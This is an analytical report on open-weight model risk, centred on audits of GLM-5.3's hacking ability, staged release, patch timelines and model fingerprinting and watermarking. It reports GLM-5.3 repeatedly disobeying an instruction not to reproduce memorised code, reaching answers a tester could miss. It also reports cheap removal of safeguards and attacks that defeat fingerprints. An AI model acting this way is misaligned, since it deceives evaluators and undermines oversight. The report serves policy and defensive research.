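Its successor, GLM-5.3, attracted more attention. Z.ai had trained it on practice hacking tasks and reported a score of 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests how well a model finds known software flaws. That was higher than the score of Anthropic's Fable 5, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai delayed releasing the weights by two weeks for more safety testing and published them in August 2026. At least four organisations then published audits: the US government's Center for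 AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on 17 September, Anthropic on 29 September, and Irregular and Japan's AI Safety Institute in late October.

CAISI, Anthropic and the Japanese institute all used ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks based on known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model has to write code that exploits each flaw, and the test software runs the code to check what it achieves.

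*Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that in a test by Anthropic, GLM-5.3 produced a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Claude Mythos Preview did so in 56. A difference of six attempts could easily be chance, so the test did not show that Mythos Preview was better. On a second test of 100 tasks from other open-source software, GLM-5.3 scored 4% and Mythos Preview 6%. Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 both scored zero, which Anthropic took as a sign that GLM-5.3 had crossed a threshold.

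The Japanese institute gave partial credit, up to 16 points per task. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports these results:

| Model | Average score (out of 16) | Tasks reaching the most serious stage | Tasks reaching any of the top three stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 8.34 | 8 | 31 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.22 | 1 | 19 |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.37 | 0 | 5 |

At the most serious stage, the attacker controls what the program does next. GLM-5.3 succeeded at this stage eight times, and in seven of those it could run any code it chose. CAISI gave GLM-5.3 a higher average, about 9.8, but it counted the best of three attempts at each task, while the Japanese institute allowed only one. Z.ai's own figure was about 8.7.

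These results agree well, but partly because everyone used the same tasks. ExploitBench runs V8 without the other protections in a real browser. The flaws are also public, so a model may have learned about them in training, and its success does not show that it can find new ones.

Anthropic has some evidence that GLM-5.3 can find and exploit unknown software flaws. An Anthropic researcher had the model work on a local copy of a popular browser for a day, with less than an hour of human attention. Vonk reports that the model found several unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. This result is more worrying than any of the scores, though it comes from one session led by an expert.

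**How a test can fail.** The Japanese institute almost reached the opposite conclusion. On 2 October it had reported, based on GLM-5.2, that advanced exploit-writing ability had spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent. When it first tested GLM-5.3, the model averaged 0.61 points, compared with 2.80 for GLM-5.2.

The institute checked its records and found that GLM-5.3 had submitted no code for grading in 32 of the 41 tasks. Staff changed three settings that affected how the test software handled the model's reasoning, and the average score rose to 8.34, but they did not establish which of the changes mattered. Without this check, the institute might have reassured defenders about a model that scored higher than Claude Opus 4.8 on these tasks. The comparison is uncertain because the institute retested the two GLM models with the new settings but kept its earlier score for Opus.

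An attacker would probably have made the same kind of correction, since anyone who runs a model can keep adjusting it until it works. The institute warns that when an open-weight model fails a test, this does not prove that it lacks the ability.

Irregular tested whether GLM-5.3 could carry out a whole attack on a network. It built 13 scenarios based on real incidents, in which the model had to choose a route, complete steps in the right order and recover from mistakes. GLM-5.3 finished three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate test, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), though the two tests were not identical. GLM-5.3's result also doesn't show how reliably it could finish the same scenarios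 again.

Tests of this kind can also overstate how good a model is at discovering flaws. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Irregular asked the model to find flaws that testers had planted in open-source software, then examined the successful runs. In about 80% of them, the model had drawn on its memory of the code. This could give away the answer, because a model that remembers the original version can notice what has changed. It would not have that advantage with a flaw that had been there from the start. Cutting off the model's internet access does not solve this problem, because the model is relying on memory.

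In other tests, Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to reproduce code from memory. The model repeatedly did so anyway and reached correct answers that way. A tester who looked only at the answers would have recorded a success and missed that the model had disobeyed the instruction.

In Anthropic's audit, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques that got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in at least 64% of simulated attempts. Vonk puts the cost of removing the safeguards at about $1,200, far less than the millions of dollars that OpenAI assumed its attacker might spend. This figure is also useful evidence about large models, since most research on tampering has used small ones and GLM-5.2 already had 750 billion parameters.

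Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but the other audits support Anthropic's main finding about hacking ability. Irregular reported that GLM-5.3 refused none of its offensive tasks. Anthropic's claim that the same simple techniques failed against Claude has less independent support.

CAISI has no competing product, though the US government has its own interest in how American and Chinese AI compare. AsiaOne reports that CAISI considered GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking at that point, about four months behind the leading American systems. In July, NIST (2026), the agency that includes CAISI, had assessed GLM-5.2 as potentially harder to manipulate through prompts than other Chinese open-weight models. NIST added that people who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, however well the model resists manipulation through prompts.

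None of these results shows how much better GLM-5.3 would become at hacking if a skilled team trained it further for that purpose, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. The audits also left out biology. A complete worst-case assessment would need both the further training and biology tests, and only Z.ai could have used one to decide against release.

### What an audit can change after release

Auditing a released model can help defenders decide which software flaws to repair first, though it cannot reverse the release. Security teams usually know of far more flaws than they can fix at once, so they rank them by severity and by whether attackers are already using them. The Japanese institute suggests also considering which flaws an open-weight model has managed to exploit. A team would confirm from the test records which flaw the model used, then check whether its organisation runs the affected software,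 has installed the fix, and exposes the software to the internet. The institute has not tested whether this method improves decisions, and it warns against postponing a repair merely because a model failed to exploit the flaw.

Irregular advises businesses to test how reliably a model follows restrictions before giving it more access or independence. This matters even to a company with no interest in hacking, because a model that breaks a rule in a test might also break one about customer data.

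Audits also give hosting platforms and governments evidence for decisions, and a developer can use the findings to improve its next model. All of this depends on audits being published quickly. CAISI published within about a month of GLM-5.3's release, but Irregular and the Japanese institute took about two months. By then Moonshot had launched Kimi K3.1 Pro, which defenders also needed to know about.

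### Who should pay

The developer has the strongest obligation to pay for a worst-case test before release. It chooses whether to publish the weights, it already has the training software and staff, and only a test at that stage can prevent a dangerous release. But a developer that pays for a test has a reason to make it easy. The developer could instead pay a fee to a government body that selects the auditor. It would still bear the cost but would have less influence over the result.

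Requiring an elaborate test for every model would be wasteful, and could stop universities and small companies from publishing harmless ones. In June 2026, Paskov and colleagues called for proportional evaluation, in which the amount of testing depends on the risk. For example, a developer whose model is far weaker than those already available might only need to remove the model's refusals and run a few standard tests. A developer whose model might exceed every other open-weight model would need to imitate a well-funded attacker and give outside auditors full access. Dombrowski and colleagues found that the danger hidden by safeguards grows with model size, which supports this approach.

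A developer following this approach would still need to know roughly how capable its model is before choosing how thoroughly to test it. If it relied on a result like the Japanese institute's first score for GLM-5.3, it would test too little. Even the least thorough level of testing should therefore include removing the model's refusals and checking that it can attempt the tasks.

Governments are better placed than private companies to pay for audits after release. The findings help everyone who runs vulnerable software, including people who would never pay for them, so private companies will probably fund too few audits. Basic tests are cheap. Running GLM-5.3 on all 41 ExploitBench tasks cost the Japanese institute an estimated $679 in model fees, although staff time and careful checking would add much more.

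Funding audits with public money also avoids a jurisdiction problem. The United States and Japan cannot easily make a Chinese company pay for an audit, but their agencies can download its model and test it themselves.

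## What does releasing a model in stages achieve?

The published audits of GLM-5.3 came out after people could download it, too late to influence the release. In a staged release, a developer widens access in steps and publishes the weights last, or never. This lets the developer see how people use the model while there is still time to respond. It also gives defenders time to repair their systems.

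### The steps between closed and open

In July 2026 Thinking Machines proposed a path to open weights that uses five kinds of access. They differ in what the developer can learn and what it can still do.

| Access | What the developer can learn | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Vetted defenders use the model through a service | Which software flaws the model finds, and how attackers might use it | Monitor use, filter requests and cut off users it has identified |
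| The public uses the model through a monitored service | How people try to misuse it | The same, but it knows less about most users |
| Customers fine-tune the model on the provider's machines | What people can make of the model with further training | Monitor training and use, keep filters running and end access |
| Vetted researchers examine the weights and activations (white-box access) | Why safeguards fail, and what the model can do without them | Choose the researchers and, if they work on its machines, keep the weights |
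| Anyone downloads the weights | Whatever outside users and testers report | Publish a better version and hope people switch |

In hosted fine-tuning, customers supply their own data and control the training but never receive the weights. Thinking Machines thinks this preserves most of the benefits of openness, though it has a commercial interest in that view because it runs such a service, Tinker. The benefits are real, however. For example, the winners of a US government contest in automated cyber defence fine-tuned a model to find and repair software flaws. Hosted fine-tuning is riskier than an ordinary chat service because it can override a model's refusals even on the provider's machines, but the provider can still close a customer's account.

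White-box access lets researchers look for weaknesses that nobody can find through a chat window. For example, Thinking Machines points out that researchers needed open weights to discover that refusal training mostly affects the first few words of a model's answer. If a developer gives a few researchers the same access before release, they could find such a weakness while the developer can still delay publication.

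However, people planning serious misuse know that the company monitors use of the model, and if they expect the weights to be released soon, they can wait. A month with little detected misuse is therefore weak evidence that the model is safe to publish.

At the last step, when a developer releases a model's weights, it gives up the ability to suspend access. According to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, in June 2026 the US government restricted Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to citizens, and Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5. A day later Z.ai released GLM-5.2 with open weights, so nobody could suspend access to it in the same way. Customers who had built products on Fable 5 might reasonably have seen this as an argument for open weights.

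### Deciding when to take the next step

Thinking Machines proposes that developers choose the most open release option that the evidence supports, then use what they learn from it to decide on the next. This process doesn't have to end in open weights.

The company says it has not decided what evidence should permit each step, how uncertainty should affect the decision, what should halt progress, or how to measure society's readiness. It plans to publish more detailed criteria. Until then, the proposal leaves much to the judgement of a company that may be under pressure to release.

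In November 2026 Concordia AI and Z.ai published a scheme that ties access to risk. Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones:

- **Green:** The developer can publish the weights, because the remaining risk is broadly acceptable even if someone maliciously fine-tunes the model.
- **Yellow:** The risk is tolerable only with further precautions. The developer might release the model in stages, admit only vetted researchers, or offer it through a service while evaluating whether to publish the weights.
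- **Red:** The model has crossed a red line, for instance in biological threats or cyberattacks, and the developer suspends the release until it has evaluated the model again.

To choose a release stage for a model, the developer considers where people will use it, who might cause harm with it, what a well-resourced team could make it do, and how much harm society could withstand. The possible users range from ordinary people with ready-made tricks for getting past refusals to organisations with as much money and expertise as the developer. With a closed service, the developer can give some of these users access and refuse others, but publishing the weights gives them all access at once.

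Tse and colleagues recommend a "holistic judgment" of these factors instead of a separate test for each. This makes sense because a model's danger depends on how the factors combine, but two developers could put the same model in different zones and both claim to have followed the framework.

Moving from yellow to green is particularly hard to justify. Most of the yellow zone's precautions stop working once people can download the model, and waiting does not make the model less capable, so something else has to justify the move. Testing might show that the danger was smaller than the developer feared, the developer might remove a dangerous ability, or defenders might fix the weaknesses the model can exploit. Tse and colleagues do not specify how much of any of these would be enough.

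For hacking, a developer could commit in advance to delaying wider release until, for example, software makers had fixed 90% of the serious flaws the model found and most affected organisations had installed the fixes. The exact percentage would be somewhat arbitrary, but outsiders could check whether the developer had met the condition, which they cannot do with a holistic judgment about whether release is safe.

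### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 (AISI, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*). It withheld the model from the public and gave about 50 organisations access through Project Glasswing, so they could look for flaws in their own software before attackers had a comparable tool.

*Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by 22 May. The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 in an earlier version.

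On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. Many of the organisations work in power, water and healthcare. Anthropic chose organisations whose software supports many others. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people.

Anthropic then took different steps with different models. In June it released Fable 5 to the public with guardrails on subjects such as cybersecurity and biology, while restricting Mythos 5, as Leodex's *Anthropic launches Claude Mythos 5 for cybersecurity, Fable 5 for public* describes. In October it expanded a programme that gives vetted security teams access with fewer safeguards. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports how three levels of access to Claude Opus 5.5 compared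 on 50 cybersecurity tasks:

| Access | Tasks that safeguards blocked |
|---|---|
| Ordinary user | 50 |
| Vetted for defensive work | 46 |
| Vetted to carry out authorised attacks on clients' systems | 0 |

At the last of these levels, the model completed 34 tasks, as many as it did with no safeguards. A company can therefore offer the same weights with very different capabilities, as long as it runs the service.

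### GLM-5.3's two weeks

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and said it would hold back the weights for about two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. Selected security partners first tested it in controlled settings. Z.ai then widened access through its service before publishing the weights. The journalists Baptista and Chen quote an observer who knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese developer had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying open weights.

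The delay set a useful precedent, but it was a weak test. Z.ai announced the approximate release date before the partners had finished, which suggests that it expected to publish whatever they found. A stage with a fixed end mainly gives advance notice of the release. Z.ai also promised to reserve the most sensitive hacking functions for verified users, but it could enforce this only on its own service.

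Z.ai also published the weights of GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller model from the same family with 320 billion parameters, while still holding back the 753-billion-parameter version, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. If Flash has much of the larger model's hacking ability, the delay gave less protection than it appeared to.

After the full release, the model's Hugging Face page, *GLM-5.3*, recorded 410,074 downloads in a month and listed 40 versions that people had fine-tuned or compressed.

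### How much time the two delays gave defenders

Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights on about 28 August, 143 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. Z.ai's delay between announcing its model and publishing the weights accounts for only 14 of those days. The other 129 passed before Z.ai's announcement, while Anthropic was keeping Mythos Preview from the public.

To benefit, defenders had to find a flaw, write a patch (a software update that fixes it) and get people to install it. Anthropic reported in May that developers took an average of two weeks to patch a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview. For installation, CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year, making exploits the top entry point* gives a figure from Verizon's annual report on data breaches. In 2025, the median time for an organisation to patch a flaw fully was 43 days, up from 32 the year before.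 That leaves:

**143 − 14 − 43 = 86 days**

On these figures, early access gave a typical organisation enough time to install a patch before anyone downloaded GLM-5.3, provided a partner reported the flaw by 2 July. Z.ai's two weeks alone would have covered about a third of the median installation time.

The 86 days are probably optimistic. By late May, developers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported, so the two-week average comes from the ones they fixed first, which were presumably easier. By convention, whoever finds a flaw gives the software's maker up to 90 days before publishing the details. If the maker used all of that time, the calculation would be:

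**143 − 90 − 43 = 10 days**

Only flaws found in the first ten days of Project Glasswing would then have been fixed in time. The 150 organisations that joined on 2 June had just 87 days before GLM-5.3's weights came out, so with a 90-day wait for a patch, they could not have installed one in time.

A median also gives little information about the slowest organisations. CyberScoop reports that the more than 13,000 organisations Verizon studied fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on a US government list of flaws that attackers were known to be using. The 43-day median therefore presumably covers only the flaws that organisations finished fixing.

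*Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) gives a median of only nine days, using data that Abbasi's company, Qualys, supplied to Verizon. The two figures appear to measure different things. Abbasi counts each occurrence of a flaw separately, so an organisation that fixes a flaw on 99 computers and misses one is credited with 99 fixes. Verizon's figure is the time taken to fix a flaw fully. The longer figure is more relevant here, because one unpatched computer can be enough to let an attacker in. Even by Abbasi's measure, 35% of occurrences were still open 28 days after the flaw joined the government's list, and 9% had no near-term prospect of repair. Qualys sells tools for this work, so it has a reason to emphasise the problem.

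These figures also predate Mythos Preview. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point* (2026) notes that the report uses data from 2025. Organisations may have become faster at patching since then, or the large number of newly discovered flaws may have slowed them down. Anthropic reports that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times the usual number of patches.

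Ending the period at GLM-5.3 may make it too short. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 wrote working exploits almost as often as Mythos Preview, but on Z.ai's own figures it scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 76.5%. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking ability, which also suggests that a model of equal ability would take longer to appear. The period would be 211 days if it ended instead on 4 November, when Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. That would leave 154 days for finding flaws if patches took two weeks to write, or 78 if they took 90 days.

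### Finding flaws is not fixing them

Those calculations assume that someone is available to write each patch. Much of the software companies depend on is open source, and volunteers often maintain it. Anthropic found that checking, reporting and fixing flaws had become the bottleneck, and some maintainers asked it to send reports more slowly.

The backlog has since grown. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) tracks Anthropic's public record of flaws in open-source software:

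| | 8 September | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Findings | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Marked as fixed | 202 | 217 |
| Marked as duplicates | 2 | 1,670 |

In eight weeks Anthropic added almost 12,000 findings and 15 fixes. Some findings were also of doubtful value. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports, rated six as low severity and had nine still to assess. The security expert Bruce Schneier had already complained about the lack of patches and published detail, and in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* he objected to having to take the company's word for its results.

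These figures show a serious problem but cover only part of the project. The record leaves out flaws that partners found in their own products, which the finders can often fix themselves. Mozilla's 271 fixes alone outnumber the 217 in the record. Anthropic also reports that business customers used a weaker public model, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. By October, Anthropic had counted at least 129,000 verified flaws from Project Glasswing between April and July, but the number that partners fixed matters more.

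VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws that it credits Anthropic with finding, and it takes this as evidence that the danger was exaggerated. The low number might equally mean that defenders fixed the flaws in time, or that attackers did not yet have good enough tools to exploit them.

A large backlog can make early access harmful in one respect, because the unfixed findings have to be kept secret and a list of thousands would be extremely useful to a thief. Withholding early access is not obviously safer, though, because the flaws exist whether or not anyone has listed them, and a model like GLM-5.3 may find them anyway. If repairs are the bottleneck, the next programme of this kind should probably spend less on finding flaws and more on paying people to fix them. Anthropic said in June that it intended to shift its support in that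 direction.

### Who gets early access

Vetting tends to favour large organisations. Help Net Security's *Anthropic: Claude Mythos identified 10,000+ software flaws* lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and Nvidia among the first Glasswing partners. These companies have security staff who can meet Anthropic's requirements and handle hundreds of reports, but a small hospital or a volunteer who maintains one popular program may not.

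Anthropic replies that fixing its partners' software protects everyone who uses it. When Microsoft fixes Windows, a hospital outside Project Glasswing can install the patch. This is a good reason to start with large suppliers, but doing so helps less with software that an organisation wrote for itself, or with old equipment that nobody supports.

Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need the most advanced tools. In June it had about 200 partners, at most one for every thousand that would need access. It launched a wider programme with three levels of access in October, more than a month after people could download GLM-5.3. Vetting can be too slow to help most defenders before attackers get an open-weight equivalent.

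Restrictions can also block defenders during an attack. Axios reports that Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 during its breach because the safeguards on American models had blocked its investigation. If a company that wants to keep its model closed could approve defenders within hours, the case for open weights would be weaker. For small projects, Z.ai offered to scan open-source maintainers' code, which gives them some of the model's benefit without having to run it or pass a long security review.

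### When another developer does not wait

Holding back a dangerous model for a year may achieve little if a competitor publishes a similar one the next month. *Beyond the Binary* points out that, without common standards, one company can freely publish the kind of model that another considers too dangerous. Anthropic predicted on 2 June that many other companies would have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. GLM-5.3, which came close to Mythos Preview, was available to download less than three months later.

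Supporters of staged release can accept all of this because they are trying to gain time, and even a temporary restriction can provide it. A competitor's release ends the adaptation buffer, but the patches people have already installed stay in place.

A delay matters most for the first open-weight model to reach a dangerous level, because later models add less marginal risk. Only the first model's developer can provide that delay. Z.ai was in this position with GLM-5.3, which was the most capable open-weight model for hacking when it came out. A typical organisation needs 43 days to install a patch. To give defenders that long, Z.ai would have had to wait another 29 days and risk losing customers to Moonshot or DeepSeek. A shared minimum delay for models more capable than every existing open-weight model would reduce that risk, since a rival with a similar model would have to wait too.

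## Can copies and modified versions of a model be recognised?

Within weeks of GLM-5.3's release, its Hugging Face page listed 40 modified versions. Such lists depend on people declaring which model they started from. Someone who modifies a model for a harmful purpose, or in breach of its licence, can rename it and leave out its history.

Evidence of a model's identity or ancestry is called provenance. It can answer three different questions, each with its own method:

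| Question | Method | What an investigator examines |
|---|---|---|
| Which model is this? | Fingerprint | The model's replies to secret prompts, or a pattern hidden in its weights |
| Which model does it descend from? | Statistical comparison | The weights or answers of both models |
| Which model produced this text or image? | Watermark | The text or image |

Tests of a model's text and tests of its weights can give different results. For example, a model trained on another model's outputs may produce text with that model's watermark, although it contains none of that model's weights.

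### Fingerprints

An exact copy of a model is easy to recognise by its checksum, a short code computed from a file that in practice matches only if two files are identical. But changing a single weight changes the checksum, so a developer that wants to recognise modified copies needs a mark that survives changes to the weights.

One way to recognise copies is to train the original model to give a secret reply. *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024) trained models to answer ten strings of characters, which ordinary users would almost never type, with the Japanese word for hedgehog. A suspect model that gives the same answer almost certainly descends from a marked one. Investigators can run this check through an ordinary chat service, without access to the suspect model's weights. Adding the fingerprint to a 13-billion-parameter model took less than a minute on one processor,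 and the fingerprint survived the fine-tuning that the researchers tried.

Later results also suggest that these fingerprints can survive ordinary fine-tuning. In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025), about half of the fingerprints survived fine-tuning even when a model contained 8,192 of them. That is more than enough to recognise the model, because even a few dozen correct replies to secret prompts are very unlikely to be a coincidence. *R-CoT* (2026) reports that its own trigger-based mark remained detectable more than 95% of the time after fine-tuning on mathematics problems.

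Fingerprints do much worse against someone who wants to hide a model's identity. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) attacked ten recent schemes, acting as a dishonest company hosting a copied model. They evaded all ten completely, and the model stayed useful to customers. Such a company has an advantage because it controls both what reaches the model and what users see.

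A developer can instead hide a pattern in the weights themselves. Casper and colleagues report that some of these patterns are hard to remove but remain vulnerable to distillation and to combinations of modifications. Checking for a pattern also requires the suspect model's weights, which a company offering only a chat service will not share.

### How a text watermark works

A language model writes one token at a time. It gives every possible next token a probability, and a separate program picks one. The most common watermark, which Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed in 2023, changes how the program picks. A secret key divides the vocabulary into a favoured "green" set and a "red" set, and the division changes with the preceding text. The program then makes green tokens slightly more likely. A reader won't notice, but someone with the key can count the green tokens and test whether there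 are too many:

**z = (g − pT) / √(T p (1 − p))**

Here T is the number of tokens, g is the number of green tokens, and p is the share expected to be green by chance. The top of the fraction is the surplus of green tokens, and the bottom is the standard deviation, which measures how much the count normally varies by chance.

Suppose a text has 200 tokens and half the vocabulary is green at each step. Unmarked text should contain about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of about 7.1. If the text has 130, z is 30 / 7.1, or about 4.2. Only about one in 90,000 unmarked texts would score that high, so this is a clear detection. If someone then modifies the model and its next 200-token text has only 108 green tokens, z is about 1.1. About one in eight unmarked texts would score that high, so this is weak evidence of a watermark.

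A longer text can make up for a weaker watermark. If the modified model kept producing 54% green tokens, an investigator would need about 2,800 tokens to reach a z of 4.2 again, which a long report could provide but a phishing email could not.

The investigator also has to choose how high a score counts as a detection. Researchers often accept a false-positive rate of 1%, which corresponds to a z of about 2.3. A university that checked 10,000 honest essays at that threshold would flag about 100 of them.

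### Why open models need a different watermark

The program that picks the tokens adds this kind of watermark, so the model's weights don't contain it. People who download the model can use a program that doesn't add one, just as they can leave off a filter. Tse and colleagues point out that the same is true of watermarks for images, audio and video.

Researchers have therefore tried to build the watermark into the weights. In watermark distillation, the developer trains a copy of the model to imitate the probabilities of a watermarked one, so that the copy favours green tokens no matter which program is used to generate text. GaussMark makes small, secret random changes to some of the weights, then tests whether those changes make the model more likely to produce a given text.

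Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*, tested whether such watermarks survive the changes people ordinarily make to open models. They modified watermarked versions of Llama-2-7B and generated 100 texts of 200 tokens with each modified model. The table shows how often they detected the watermark at a false-positive rate of 5%, so a score near 5% means the watermark is gone.

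| Change to the model | Watermark distillation | GaussMark |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 99% |
| Compression to 4 bits per weight (one common method) | 98% | 97% |
| Removal of half the weights (one common method) | 100% | 97% |
| Equal merge with the unmarked original | 50% | 68% |
| Light fine-tuning on web text, 500 steps | 76% | 86% |
| Full fine-tuning on web text, 500 steps | 35% | 48% |
| Full fine-tuning on web text, 2,500 steps | 22% | 29% |

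Compression and pruning (removing weights) do little damage to the watermark because both are meant to preserve the model's behaviour, which includes the watermark. Merging dilutes the watermark, and fine-tuning on ordinary text teaches the model to write without it. None of these changes was designed to remove the watermark, so a user could remove it by accident while adapting the model to a new task.

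More training on watermarked text helps, but not enough. Gloaguen and colleagues tried this on the much smaller GPT-2, using about 9 billion tokens instead of 40 million. After 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on web text, they detected the watermark 63% of the time instead of 47%, at a stricter false-positive rate of 1%. They warn that the approach would be expensive for larger models.

### Newer watermarks and the 2026 tests

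In *MarkTune*, Zhao, Wu and Block (2025) start with GaussMark's random changes, then train the model further, rewarding it for text the detector recognises and penalising it for losing quality. At a 1% false-positive rate, this raised detection on news-style text from 71% to 98% for Llama-2-7B. The watermark survived mild automatic paraphrasing 84% of the time and stronger paraphrasing 27% of the time. Zhao and colleagues report substantial detection after 1,500 steps of light fine-tuning, but this changes a model less than the full fine-tuning that did the most damage in the earlier tests.

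*OpenStamp* (2026) builds the watermark into the model's last layer, which turns its internal calculations into token probabilities. Its developers claim it resists paraphrasing and fine-tuning better than existing methods. Three months later, Shekhar, Samaraweera and Howard (2026) tested it on two 7-billion-parameter models in *Watermark Evidence under Open-Weight LLM Modification*. They detected the watermark in 86% to 95% of texts after compression or pruning, but in only 29% and 12% after 500 steps of light fine-tuning. Their texts were 64 tokens long, and detection rates would probably have been higher with longer ones. They found no false positives in 500 unmarked texts per model, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.6%.

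Watermarks have proved easier to protect against merging. Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026), in *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*, note that people have shared more than 40,000 merged models on Hugging Face. They simulated merges while training the watermark, much as some tamper-resistance methods simulate attacks during training. This raised detection by an average of 25 percentage points for one common merging method. Fine-tuning still cut detection from about 98% to 15–25% on the subject of the fine-tuning and 28–40% on other subjects.

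These watermarks can therefore identify text from an unmodified or compressed model fairly well, but are unreliable once someone has fine-tuned it.

### Inferring descent

If the developer added no mark, or the mark is gone, an investigator can look for similarities between a model and its suspected original. *Instructional Fingerprinting* shows that the obvious method, measuring the distance between the two models' weights, can fail. On its measure, three unrelated models were between 115 and 145 units from Llama 2. Known descendants were anywhere from 0.7 to 189 units away, so one descendant was farther from Llama 2 than all three unrelated models.

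*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) uses a statistical test instead. Training normally starts from random weights, so the test checks whether two models started from separate random weights or share a starting point. It creates rearranged copies of one model that would be just as likely as the original if the two models were independent. Two independent models would have only a 1 in 100 chance of being more alike than all of 99 rearranged pairs. Zhu and colleagues tested all 210 pairs among 21 open-weight models and correctly identified every related pair. The test still worked when one of the models had been extensively fine-tuned.

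This version of the test makes assumptions about the models' structure, which people sometimes change. For example, Solar-10.7B reuses the weights of Mistral-7B but has 48 layers instead of 32 (*FNF*, 2026). Zhu and colleagues' second test can find shared parts within different models, but it lacks the same exact guarantee.

When the weights are secret, an investigator can compare the suspect model's answers with those of the model it may derive from. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) gives both models many varied prompts and counts how often they predict the same next token. Because any two competent models will often agree, it then checks how often the suspect agrees with unrelated control models. This kind of test can show that two models are related but not which came first, as *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) points out.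 Release dates may settle the order if they are reported honestly.

Comparing two models takes little compute, but comparing every pair on a platform takes a lot, because n models form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. For 10,000 models, that is about 50 million comparisons, which would take a single machine 19 months at one second each. Gloaguen and colleagues mention almost 200,000 models on Hugging Face, which would require about 20 billion comparisons, and people keep uploading more models.

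The number of false matches also grows with the number of comparisons. If 1% of comparisons between unrelated models gave a false match, 50 million comparisons would produce up to 500,000 of them. A stricter threshold, with a false match rate of one in a million, would cut this to about 50, but the test would then miss more real relationships.

A more practical approach is to compare each model with perhaps 100 well-known base models. For 10,000 models, that takes only a million comparisons, and it would catch most derivatives if most people start from popular models. It would miss families that descend from an obscure or stolen model.

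**Merged models.** A merged model has several parents, but Casper and colleagues say that existing methods mostly assume one and cannot accurately measure how much each parent contributed. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) partly addresses this with a method that identifies a set of likely ancestors instead of a single parent. Its developers tested the method on 455 models, each with at most 3 billion parameters.

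**Models trained on another's answers.** A distilled model may share no weights with its teacher, so comparing their weights may not show that they are related. A watermark can help because a student tends to pick up its teacher's preference for "green" tokens, the ones the watermark favours. *TextSeal* (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on a larger model's watermarked solutions to up to 5,000 mathematics problems, and all three watermarks it tried were detectable in the student. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) found the same with a different design, although students trained on unmarked text triggered slightly more false alarms than intended.

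The teacher's developer has to add the watermark before anyone collects the answers. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) notes that such measures cannot protect answers collected earlier, so they may not settle existing disputes over distillation.

Distillation is hard to detect without a watermark. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) finds it easier when the investigator has an earlier version of the suspect model. The method measures which candidate teacher's answers have become more likely in the new version than in the earlier one. Outsiders could in principle try this on Kimi K3.1 Pro, since its predecessor's weights are public. But the candidate teachers may have been trained on one another's outputs, so a resemblance to Claude could come from distilling a third model that was itself trained on Claude's outputs.

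### False accusations

In July 2025 a group called HonestAGI accused Huawei of building its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 14B. The group's paper, *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025), reported a correlation of 0.927 between statistical patterns in the two models' weights, far higher than for the other pairs it compared. Huawei's AI lab replied the next day that it had not built the model by further training another company's model, according to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). The Decoder reports that HonestAGI's analysis was later deleted from the code-sharing site GitHub.

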